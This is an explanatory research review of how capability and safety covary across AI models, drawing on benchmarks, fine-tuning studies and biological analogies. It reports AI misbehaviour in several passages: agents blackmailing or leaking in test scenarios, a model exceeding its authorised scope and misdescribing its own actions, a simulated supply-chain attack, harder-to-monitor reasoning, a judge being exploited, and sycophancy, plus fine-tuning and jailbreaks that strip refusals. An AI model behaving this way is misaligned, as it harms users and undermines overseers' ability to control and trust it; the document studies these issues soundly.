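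A pooled correlation also depends on which models the researcher includes. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out that the range of models matters because capability is strongly correlated with release date and training compute. In a sample spanning several years, anything else that changed over that time, such as the amount of safety training, will also be correlated with capability.

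### An audit of agent-safety tests

*Safety, or Just Capability?* compared real models across and within organisations, using four safety tests on up to 22 models that nine organisations released in 2024 and 2025. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels them safe or unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in material it reads, and AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Each model's capability score was the average of its standardised results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

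The researchers also measured two safety outcomes outside these tests. They recorded how often each model avoided blackmail or leaking information across 100 decisions in fictional scenarios, and how safely it responded to 50 forbidden requests under three jailbreak templates. They later added newer models, bringing the total to 41 from 12 organisations, but left one model out of the blackmail analysis. The table gives the rank correlations with capability, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

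| Outcome | First 21 models | Expanded set | Average within organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding blackmail or leaking | −0.44 (−0.85 to +0.09) | −0.16 (−0.54 to +0.22) | −0.14 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | +0.08 | +0.34 (+0.03 to +0.60) | +0.26 |

Both intervals for blackmail and leaking include zero. Among the 19 new models alone, the correlation was +0.07, but the data do not establish that the relationship changed between the older and newer models, because the interval for the change runs from −0.25 to +0.78.

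The averages within organisations conceal large differences:

| Outcome | Anthropic (5 models) | OpenAI (8) | Qwen (5) | Meta (4) | Google (4) | Mistral (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding blackmail or leaking | +0.71 | +0.59 | −0.90 | −0.40 | −0.60 | −1.00 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | +0.67 | +0.64 | +0.80 | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 |

These results do not show that capability makes Anthropic's models safer and Mistral's more dangerous. With four unrelated models, chance alone gives a rank correlation of at least 0.4, positive or negative, three times out of four, and a perfect ordering one time in 12. An organisation's models are also not always successive versions. OpenAI's, for example, included three sizes of GPT-4.1.

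The evidence for differences between developers is stronger. Among three models with similar capability scores, OpenAI's o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaking in 99 per cent of decisions, xAI's Grok-4.3 in 70 per cent and DeepSeek-V3 in 19 per cent. Across the seven organisations with at least three models each, differences between organisations accounted for about half of the variation in this outcome left after adjusting for capability, and for about two-thirds of the variation in jailbreak resistance. Correcting for the small number of models lowers these shares to 34 and 57 per cent. Some of the difference could still come from capability, because MMLU and GPQA don't measure skill at using tools or planning.

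The audit also shows how easily a small sample can suggest a trade-off. Among the first seven models, those best at recognising harmless records in R-Judge tended to do worst on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When the researchers drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The result from 18 models is also unstable, since leaving out one organisation's models can move it anywhere from −0.22 to +0.39.

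The researchers call all their analyses exploratory. They planned each stage after seeing the results of the one before, and nobody independently recorded when they wrote down their predictions. They also ran each model only once per test.

### Successive versions of the same model

Comparing a model with its predecessor removes many of the differences between developers. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for nine product lines in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*. They gave agents 40 scenarios in which breaking a rule would help to meet a performance target. In one, an agent has to invite 50 eligible patients to join a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. It can report the shortfall or falsify the laboratory results of patients who don't qualify. A panel of language models judged how often each agent intentionally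 broke the rules.

| Product line | Older version | Newer version | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 to 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% | +22.8 |
| GPT-5.1 to 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% | +14.9 |
| Qwen, small | 39.2% | 43.8% | +4.5 |
| Kimi K2 to K2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% | −1.3 |
| GLM-4.6 to 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% | −5.4 |
| MiniMax M2 to M2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% | −6.6 |
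| Qwen, large | 35.4% | 28.8% | −6.7 |
| Gemini Pro 3.0 to 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% | −11.8 |

The rate of violations rose in four lines and fell in five, and the average change was only +1.3 points. Sampling error could easily explain every change except the increases for Grok and GPT. Li and colleagues did not measure capability, so their results do not give a correlation between capability and violations. But if newer versions are generally more capable, and capability strongly affected this kind of misconduct in every line, most of the lines should have moved in the same direction.

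Differences between the product lines mostly persisted. Across the nine lines, the older and newer rates have a correlation of 0.79. This falls to 0.45 without the GPT and Claude lines, which had the lowest rates both times.

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a study of models that read both text and images, reports that alignment drift, a change in safety behaviour between releases, also differed by developer. Attacks succeeded 8 per cent more often against newer GPT models and 10 per cent more often against newer Claude models, but 7 per cent less often against newer Pixtral models and 5 per cent less often against newer Qwen models. Claude was still the least harmful family and Pixtral the most harmful, but the gap between them narrowed. This may partly be regression to the mean, since an unusually good or bad test result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

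Safety can rise and fall between generations of a single line of models. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) describes a search for attacks on four generations of Google's Gemma models. The attacks produced harmful content 19.0 per cent of the time with Gemma 2, 33.7 per cent with Gemma 3 and 12.3 per cent with Gemma 4. Gemma 3 did worse than the other two in all three repetitions of the experiment, though three repetitions are too few to establish statistical significance. A researcher who extrapolated from Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 alone would have expected Gemma 4 to be less safe than Gemma 3.

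The results also differ by type of harm. The main weakness of the first three generations, cybercrime, nearly disappeared in Gemma 4, but attacks aimed at misinformation still succeeded 52.8 per cent of the time. A single safety score for each version would hide this difference.

### Developer effects in factor analyses

Factor analysis looks for a few underlying dimensions that explain why scores on many tests vary together. If developers have distinctive priorities, one of these dimensions might separate one company's models from the rest. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found such a dimension using principal component analysis, a related method. The first component, general capability, captured about half of the variance. Models scored high on the second if they were good at acting as agents but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five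 models that scored highest on this second component were all versions of Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

This component was only borderline significant, but later data support part of it. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), most generations of Claude have been better at software engineering than their general capability would predict. The weakness in mathematics may be fading, since the math scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general level.

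Epoch AI suggests that test scores might rise together because one ability underlies them all, or because developers work separately on many abilities that customers want. Either would produce a strong general component. The Claude component is weak evidence for the second explanation, because a company that concentrated on coding agents did not automatically get the best model at mathematics. Capability and safety may likewise rise together only because developers work on both.

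*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest factor analysis of safety tests so far, covering 134 models' results on eight tests. Three factors, named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77 per cent of the variance, compared with 47 per cent for one factor. Refusal strictness was almost unrelated to truthfulness (0.01), and models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The analysis did not include a separate component for developers.

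Their data do suggest that models from the same developer resemble one another. A short test could tell the two models apart in all but 41 of the 8,911 possible pairs. In 24 of those 41 pairs, both models came from the same company, although most of the possible pairs joined models from different companies.

*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) offers a way to include such effects by giving each model family its own underlying variables. It finds that performance improves with scale differently across families and tests. It covers only capability, but researchers could add safety tests to estimate how developers differ and how safety changes with capability within each family.

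### Common descent and Felsenstein's contrasts

An ordinary correlation treats each model as independent evidence, but models with a common ancestor are not independent, because they may have inherited the same traits from it. The biologist Joseph Felsenstein described this problem for species in 1985, using an example of 40 species that form two groups of 20 close relatives. If the ancestors of the two groups happened to differ in two traits, those traits could be strongly correlated across all 40 species but unrelated within each group. The 40 species would then provide only one comparison relevant to that correlation, the one between the two groups.

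*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined over 350 language models and found that on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Models from the same provider or with similar architectures were more likely to agree in this way. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) compared the scores of related models and found typical correlations of 0.44 to 0.65 between a base model and its instruction-trained version, about 0.78 within a series of versions, and about 0.90 within a series of checkpoints. These figures depend on which scores are used. For one checkpoint series, the correlation was 0.90 with one combination of scores and 0.56 with another.

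Felsenstein's remedy was to analyse differences between relatives, called independent contrasts. Two sister species differ only because of what has happened since they separated, so the difference between them is independent of changes elsewhere in the family tree. The calculation has four steps:

1. Find the difference in each trait between two neighbouring species.
2. Divide it by the square root of the total length of the branches that separate them, because longer branches allow more change.
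3. Replace the pair with an estimate of their common ancestor, and allow for the uncertainty of that estimate by lengthening its branch.
4. Repeat until only the root of the tree remains.

The nine models in the invented example give eight contrasts. Because each version descends directly from the one before, six of the contrasts are steps from one version to the next, and each step adds 10 points of capability and removes 5 points of safety. The other two compare developers. If the three lineages separated four version-lengths before the first models in the table, the correlation between capability and safety is −0.5 across the contrasts, compared with +0.6 across the models themselves.

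The method assumes that traits drift up or down at random, with no general trend. Capability has a trend, since developers try to raise it in every version. If each new version gained capability and, for unrelated reasons, lost some candour, the contrasts would still show a negative correlation. A better test would be whether the versions that gained the most capability also lost the most candour. The invented data can't be used for this test because all the steps are the same size.

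### Inheritance in the Hugging Face family trees

Such trends are common in the family trees on Hugging Face. Laufer and colleagues found that the licence changed in about 15 per cent of 320,065 links between a parent model and its offspring. Of these changes, 84 per cent followed a single ordering of the 20 most common licences, running broadly from restrictive to permissive. If the changes had been random, switches from one licence to another should have been about as common as switches back. The model's task changed in 23 per cent of links, and 95 per cent of those changes followed a single ordering of tasks.

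Models of the same generation, whether siblings or cousins, generally resembled each other more than models of different generations did. A method based only on how recently two models separated would miss this pattern.

The trees also show that a simple count of models can be misleading. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants on Hugging Face. Of its 18 direct offspring, 13 were quantisations, which are compressed copies, and only two of the 18 had offspring of their own. Testing all 147 models in this tree would reveal much less about how capability and safety vary than testing 147 unrelated models.

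Contrasts require a family tree of the models, which developers often don't publish. *PhyloLM* (2024) estimates relationships from the text that models generate. It treats a prompt as a gene and a model's continuation as a variant of that gene, then groups models that tend to continue prompts in the same way. The method recovered known families without access to the weights. It could mistake a model trained on the output of another company's model for a descendant of that model, although the trained model may have inherited some of the other's traits.

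### Which correlation answers which question

| Question | Most relevant evidence |
|---|---|
| Which supplier's model is likely to be safer? | Differences between the models on sale |
| How will safety change in the next version? | Changes between earlier versions in the same lineage |
| What will one training step do? | Differences between a model's answers to the same prompt |

A customer choosing a supplier can use the correlation between capability and safety without knowing its cause. If the three invented developers were the only suppliers, the most capable models would be safer on average. But testing the models' safety directly would be better, because a correlation of 0.6 leaves almost two-thirds of the variance in safety unexplained.

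Average safety across the market depends on both the relationship across models and the relationship within each lineage. Suppose the second version from each of the three invented developers starts with a third of the market, and adoption then favours capability, giving the models relative fitnesses of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The selection term in the Price equation is +3.3 points of safety, because users move towards developer C, the safest supplier. If every developer then replaces its model with the third version, the transmission term is −5 points, so average safety falls by 1.7 points despite the move towards C.

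A developer forecasting its next version should start with its own lineage, but past changes in that lineage include intended effects as well as side effects. If the developer added safety training to every version, safety may have risen even though the capability training alone would have lowered it. To isolate the side effect, the developer can train two candidates from the same parent with identical safety training and give only one of them the new capability training. The difference in safety between them estimates the side effect of the capability training. Several such pairs would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

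Even the developer's own earlier versions are a poor guide to the effect of a single training step. The relevant correlation is the one among answers to the same prompt, which corresponds to the heritable covariance matrix G. The correlation across all of a model's answers can have the opposite sign, as the pooled correlation did for the three invented developers.

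## Safety properties lost when capability is selected

Researchers have often measured how capability training changes a model's refusal of harmful requests. They have less often measured how it changes a model's willingness to admit uncertainty, and they have rarely published measurements of honest reporting or staying within authorised scope. All of these properties can decline, though probably for different reasons.

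### Three explanations of a loss

Capability training can weaken a safety property in three ways. It can select against the property directly, as when a test gives no credit for admitting ignorance. It can also select for something else and weaken the property as a correlated response. The third way is forgetting, in which training neither rewards nor punishes the property, so nothing maintains it when changes to the weights damage it.

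Biologists have proposed the same three explanations for why Mexican cave fish lost their eyes. Eyes use energy, so blind fish could have an advantage in the dark. A signal that enlarges the fish's jaws during development also disrupts the growth of their eyes. And mutations that damage eyes do no harm where there is no light, so they can accumulate.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
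|---|---|
| Direct selection | Changing only the safety property of an answer changes its score |
| Correlated response | The loss depends on what the training rewards, even though the property itself does not affect the score |
| Forgetting | Any training that changes the weights as much causes a similar loss |

### Refusal after harmless fine-tuning

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two models, now several generations old, on ordinary datasets such as Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate each answer for harm from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers rated 5.

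| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% to 31.8% | 0.3% to 16.1% |
| Dolly (everyday instructions) | 4.5% to 23.9% | 0.6% to 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about pictures) | – | 0% to 18.8% |

Direct selection is an unlikely cause, because the models gained nothing in training by answering harmful requests. Qi and colleagues suggested either forgetting or a tension between being helpful and being harmless. Another of their experiments favours the second explanation. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten non-toxic examples that taught it to call itself absolutely obedient and to carry out harmless instructions. After ten passes through the examples, it gave the most harmful kind of answer 87.3 per cent of the time. These ten examples did far more damage than the whole of Alpaca, which is hard to explain if the content of the training doesn't matter.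 The test prompts repeated the instruction to be obedient, but that instruction had not overcome the models' refusals before fine-tuning.

Later work has tried to explain why harmless fine-tuning weakens refusal. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several proposals, including that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer, and that it depends on a small number of weights. If the first proposal is right, training on answers that all begin by helping the user would change exactly the words on which refusal depends. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism that directs harmful requests towards a refusal, which would explain why refusal is easy to lose and easy to recover.

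*RefusalGuard* (2026) also concludes that forgetting alone does not adequately explain the loss. However, its main demonstration used ten harmful examples that taught compliance. Such training selects directly against refusal, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of harmless data.

### Refusal after training in reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared three of them with Qwen-32B-Instruct, the model all three were built on, by asking each model 1,000 harmful questions. Qwen-32B-Instruct gave harmful answers 16.7 per cent of the time, compared with 29.5 per cent for LIMO, 50.7 per cent for a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and 60.4 per cent for s1.1.

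Loss of safety can be a concern even when the data used to teach reasoning is harmless. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) describes a set of 10,000 examples, 55 per cent of them mathematical. A keyword search flagged 1.5 per cent of the examples, nearly all because they mentioned the poison ricin in a scientific context.

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) makes a more controlled comparison with Qwen3 models, which use the same weights to answer with or without visible reasoning.

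| Qwen3 size (billions of weights) | Unsafe answers without reasoning | Unsafe answers with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7 | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4 | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8 | 18.3% | 20.0% |

The difference for the largest model was just short of statistically significant. When Latif and colleagues also counted harmful material in the models' reasoning, the unsafe rate rose clearly at all four model sizes, by 5.2 to 13.4 percentage points.

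Forgetting alone cannot explain these differences, because the same weights produced both the refusals and the harmful answers. A model may refuse less when it reasons because working through a problem makes it more likely to complete the task. Its developers may also have given it less safety training in reasoning mode, and the comparison does not distinguish between these explanations.

### When capability training leaves refusal intact

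Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, found no average loss of safety after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. They also explained why there might be none. Suppose a model can follow several reasoning paths on a given prompt, each with a probability g of success and s of a safe answer. Training multiplies the probability of each path by a weight w, which grows with g, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The change in safety is:

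Change in average s = Cov(s, w) / E(w)
w = exp(g/β)

Here β sets the penalty for departing from the starting model. Cho and colleagues present the formula as an upper limit on the size of the change, but under their assumptions it gives the change exactly. The formula is the selection term of the Price equation, with w/E(w) as fitness. If safety and success are independent, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same.

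This argument has a weakness, because the formula treats each prompt separately. The model earns no mathematics reward however it responds to a harmful request, so the formula predicts no change in its response. But a real model uses the same weights for all prompts, so a change in how it responds to one can also change how it responds to another.

The measurements partly support the argument. Across five sets of harmful prompts, the average rate of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points after reinforcement learning, but rose by 24.8 points after supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples. The average for reinforcement learning hides a difference between starting models, which is visible in BeaverTails, the largest set:

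| Starting model | Harmful answers before | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 62.6% | 38.0% and 52.6% | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.1% | 28.2% | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.3% | 14.9% and 17.1% | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9.9% | 15.7% | 27.5% and 50.3% |

The large improvements came from a mathematics model that refused little to begin with. The safest starting model became less safe on this set, by more than sampling error would easily explain, but showed no clear change on the other four. Reinforcement learning still reduced safety much less than supervised fine-tuning did, possibly because it makes some of the model's own answers more common, whereas both fine-tuned models imitated reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 and may have picked up other behaviors from it.

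Safety can also improve greatly during training, as it did in OLMo 3, a family of open models whose developers published intermediate versions. Latif and colleagues found that the base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0 per cent of the requests in SORRY-Bench, a test of refusal. The final conversational model did so for 3.9 per cent and the final reasoning model for 7.6 per cent. These two models had different training data, so reasoning may not explain the gap between them. However, training on preferences between pairs of answers made both models less safe than they had been after supervised fine-tuning.

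The researchers also tested variants that had reinforcement learning without the earlier stages. Unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench depended heavily on the type of task:

| Training task | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.0% |
| Following instructions | 10.3% |
| Code | 25.7% |
| Mathematics | 35.1% |
| General | 55.7% |

This pattern fits a correlated response better than forgetting, because the kind of task mattered so much. The comparison was not controlled, since the variants also differed in their data. The mathematics model was slightly less safe than the base model on a second test.

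### What safety training restores and what it costs

A small amount of training can restore much of the lost refusal. Huang and colleagues trained each of their reasoning models on 1,000 safety examples, which took 10 to 15 minutes for s1.1 on eight processors. One set of examples, DirectRefusal, paired harmful questions with a short, fixed thought and an immediate refusal, while the other, SafeChain, contained long reasoning. Latif and colleagues used only 30 prompts, half of them harmful, to restore refusal in VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model.

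| Model and safety data | Harmful answers before reasoning training | After it | After safety training | Change in reasoning accuracy from safety training (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1, DirectRefusal | 16.7% | 60.4% | 0.8% | −23.2 |
| s1.1, SafeChain | 16.7% | 60.4% | 30.8% | −7.1 |
| DeepSeek, DirectRefusal | 16.7% | 50.7% | 6.3% | −15.2 |
| DeepSeek, SafeChain | 16.7% | 50.7% | 42.1% | −1.0 |
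| LIMO, DirectRefusal | 16.7% | 29.5% | 1.2% | −14.6 |
| LIMO, SafeChain | 16.7% | 29.5% | 30.5% | −8.1 |
| VibeThinker, 30 prompts | 10.5% | 15.4% | 9.9% | −0.5 |

The last column shows what Huang and colleagues called the safety tax, which *SAVeR²* (2026) formally defines as the drop in a reasoning model's performance between the start and the end of safety training. This loss of capability under selection for safety is the reverse of the loss of safety that made the training necessary. The accuracy figures come from GPQA for the first three models and from a set of 200 mathematics problems for VibeThinker.

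DirectRefusal made all three models safer than their common ancestor but erased their gains on GPQA. Since every DirectRefusal example contained the same short thought, the models may have learned to stop thinking as well as to refuse. The accuracy loss would then be a correlated response to how the examples were written. Training on SafeChain's longer reasoning reduced accuracy less, but it also restored less safety and did not make LIMO any safer. Reasoning length may not fully explain these results, because *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study in which shorter reasoning gave a better balance between safety and accuracy.

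Latif and colleagues used a form of artificial selection. At each step they made 30 randomly altered copies of VibeThinker, scored the copies' answers for safety and helpfulness, and moved the model's weights towards those of the better-scoring copies while pulling them back towards their original values. Without that pull, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The result needs repeating because it comes from one training run, the researchers had seen results on the test prompts during earlier experiments, and the same model judged both training and test answers.

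Restored refusal may also be poorly targeted. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety methods on a model with 7 billion weights. With either method, the model refused every harmful request stated openly in a long text, but it refused less reliably when it had to piece the request together from fragments. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.6 per cent to 41.2 per cent with one method and 36.4 per cent with the other.

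In Qi and colleagues' earlier experiment, mixing 500 safety examples into Alpaca reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 31.8 to 19.7 per cent, still well above the original model's 5.5 per cent. Doubling the number of safety examples did not reduce the rate further.

If a model that has stopped refusing harmful requests quickly relearns to refuse them from examples, this suggests that it could still recognise them. But a model that had never learned to refuse might learn just as quickly from the same examples. Researchers would have to train such a model for comparison to find out.

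### Admitting uncertainty

The case for direct selection is clearer when a model admits that it doesn't know something. Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". In 2025 Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that such scoring rewards guessing. The reasoning has four steps:

1. Let p be the probability that the model's best guess is right. Guessing earns p points on average, and declining earns 0.
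2. Guessing is therefore better whenever p is above 0, however doubtful the guess.
3. In group-based reinforcement learning, one correct guess raises the group's average reward above 0. Any answer that declined is then below average, and training makes it less likely. If every guess is wrong, declining earns the same as guessing and gains nothing.
4. When developers compare finished models by accuracy, they favour the ones that guess.

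Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 of 100 four-option questions without guessing. The first answers "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses on those 40, which on average raises its score to 70 but adds 30 wrong answers. Replacing "I don't know" with a guess raises the expected score even if nothing else changes, so by Sober's test there is selection against admitting uncertainty.

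As with sycophancy that users reward, the remedy has to change how answers are judged. Reflection AI did this for part of Beam's reinforcement learning. A correct answer earned 1, declining earned 0.5 and a wrong answer earned 0. Under this scoring, answering earns more on average than declining only when the answer is more than 50 per cent likely to be correct. An answer with a 30 per cent chance of being correct earns 0.3 on average, so the model should decline.

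An earlier five-level scheme also distinguished confident answers from hedged ones. The company dropped it because the model learned to exploit the judge, which inferred confidence from the wording.

Reflection AI compared Beam's answers at low and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers. Before reinforcement learning, Beam gave wrong answers at high effort to 41 per cent of the test questions it declined at low effort, compared with 12 per cent afterwards. Its accuracy on questions it already knew stayed roughly the same, so it had not learned to decline everything. The tasks that taught Beam to give fewer of these wrong answers made up about 3 per cent of the reinforcement learning mix.

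As with Qwen3, the 41 per cent measures the effect of more reasoning with the weights unchanged. It does not measure damage from accuracy-only training, because Beam had already learned from examples of declining and reinforcement learning had not yet begun. To measure how much ordinary reinforcement learning would have eroded Beam's willingness to decline, the company would have to repeat the run without that 3 per cent.

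### Honest reporting and authorised scope

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope or for telling users what work it had done. In some tests it described its actions inaccurately. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, which relays The Wall Street Journal's reporting, the model did worse than its predecessor on two unnamed safety evaluations.

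At the same time, the model had become less prone to what OpenAI calls "laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model sometimes carried on without asking permission and used outside tools when this could be unsafe. Jain said it was difficult to balance keeping an agent within its scope with letting it push through obstacles.

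Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had shown a related problem. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports on simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. GPT-6 Astra carried out an unauthorised attack on the software supply chain in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which had a smaller set of tests. OpenAI's standard safeguards were off. Some of the increase could reflect greater skill, since a model has to be able to complete such an attack to be counted. But skill does not explain why GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and then took it anyway. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less monitorable, meaning that it is harder to detect misbehaviour by reading it.

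The public evidence does not show which training pressure caused GPT-6.1 Astra's failures, and when it shelved the model OpenAI still planned to investigate the cause. All three explanations are possible:

- **Direct selection:** If training rewarded only finished tasks, an agent that stopped at a restriction would have earned less than one that ignored it. A false report of success could also have earned more than an honest report of failure.
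- **Correlated response:** Training may have rewarded persistence on tasks without any restrictions, and the habit may then have spread to tasks that had them. Beam showed the opposite problem when training it to ask for missing information led it to ask unnecessary questions elsewhere.
- **Forgetting:** The new training may have included too few tasks in which the right action was to stop and ask.

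Jain's description of a trade-off fits persistence or rewards for rule-breaking as the cause better than it fits forgetting, but it doesn't distinguish between the first two. OpenAI could test this by training copies of the same earlier version on two sets of tasks that reward persistence equally. Nothing would be off limits in the first set, while agents in the second could sometimes earn more reward by exceeding their authority. If both copies overstepped equally often in later tests, persistence itself would be the likely cause, but if only the second did, the cause would be the rewards for breaking rules. A third copy, trained for just as long on tasks that needed neither persistence nor permission, would show how much of the loss was due to forgetting.

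## Traits that spread when user approval is selected

A user's thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer can affect selection at several stages. The vote may help train a reward model, whose scores then make similar answers more likely. It may also count in a trial that the developer uses to decide whether to release a new version. At each stage, a trait can spread because users approve of it or because it accompanies something else they approve of.

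### How preference training amplifies agreement

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training on a reward model makes a chatbot agree more often with users who are wrong. Under idealised assumptions, the change in the rate of agreement follows the formula Cho and colleagues used for safety, with agreement replacing safety and reward replacing success. An answer's weight is exp(k × reward), where k is the strength of the optimisation.

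Suppose that a model agrees with mistaken users in 20 per cent of its answers to them, and that each agreement receives 0.5 more reward than a correction. Agreement rises to 29 per cent when k is 1 and to 40 per cent when k is 2.

When k is small, the direction of the change depends on which kind of answer scores higher on average, but a few very high scores can reverse it when k is large. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 90% of corrections score 0 and the other 10% score 5. Corrections average only 0.5, so weak optimisation increases agreement. At k = 1, however, the average weight is 15.7 for corrections and 2.7 for agreeing answers, so agreement falls.

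Shapira and colleagues also traced the reward back to the votes. Whether the reward favours agreement depends on the average log-odds that agreeing answers beat corrections, not on their share of the votes. For example, agreement might win 60 per cent of the votes in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 1 per cent in the tenth, where the user's mistake is obvious. It would then win 54 per cent of all votes, but its average log-odds would be −0.09. A reward model that fitted these votes exactly would score corrections slightly higher on average.

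Raters might favour agreement because it seems more supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. The second reason should matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, as with a thumbs-up button. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that using separate raters would produce less sycophantic models, but they did not test this.

The researchers tested whether real reward models score agreement above correction. For each prompt containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections and scored them with three public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. The researchers then sampled several answers from another model and kept the one with the highest score. As they sampled more answers, the one they kept was sycophantic more often on the prompts where agreement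 had scored higher, and less often on the rest.

The reward gap therefore predicts the direction of the change, but agreement itself may not cause the gap. The researchers used different instructions to produce the two kinds of answer. Those instructions may also have made the agreeing answers more encouraging, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. Sharma and colleagues' regression held other labelled features constant, so it is better evidence that raters reward agreement itself.

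### How people rate sycophantic chatbots

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair the relationship.

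Sycophancy nevertheless raised participants' ratings of answer quality by 0.38 points, their trust in the model's performance by 0.29 and their willingness to use it again by 0.51, according to the 2025 version of the paper. The Decoder reports that giving the model a neutral, machine-like tone did not remove the effect. This suggests that the effect depends more on what the answer endorses than on how friendly it sounds.

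More sycophancy does not always bring more approval, however. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared GPT-5.4-mini's default behaviour with its behaviour under three sets of instructions. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful. The researchers randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three policy questions with one of the four versions and rate it on five-point scales. They measured accuracy separately, on standard sets of questions.

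| Version | Accuracy on neutral questions | Accuracy after repeated challenges | Respect, compared with objective | Satisfaction, compared with objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53% | 82% | – | – |
| Default | 54% | 60% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 54% | 45% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 54% | 9% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

Users liked the default version better than the objective one, but they didn't like a more sycophantic version measurably better than the default. Selection for approval would therefore push an objective model towards the default but might not push it further. With about 50 people per version, though, the study could have missed a small preference for the more sycophantic version. It also didn't separate agreement from tone, so users may have liked the objective version less because of how it disagreed. A second study, in which 198 people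 revised emails with the model's feedback, found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails.

A developer could easily miss the change, because all four versions were about equally accurate on neutral questions. The difference appeared only in a test where someone challenged their answers.

People can recognise sycophancy when they look for it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.3 standard deviations more sycophantic than others. But in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), participants got no hint that two chatbots might differ, and the vast majority could not tell their styles apart. Many of those who did notice a difference thought it came from how they had worded their own questions. Users can therefore reward agreement without knowing it.

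Some users prefer candour. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found serious concerns about sycophancy in 9.46 per cent of the discussions of ChatGPT it examined. Some people complained that praise meant nothing from a model that would validate any position, and some lost motivation when they realised that their confidence rested on flattery. Others welcomed the validation as a form of therapy. People who post about a product are not a random sample of its users, so these findings don't show how many users would choose a more candid model.

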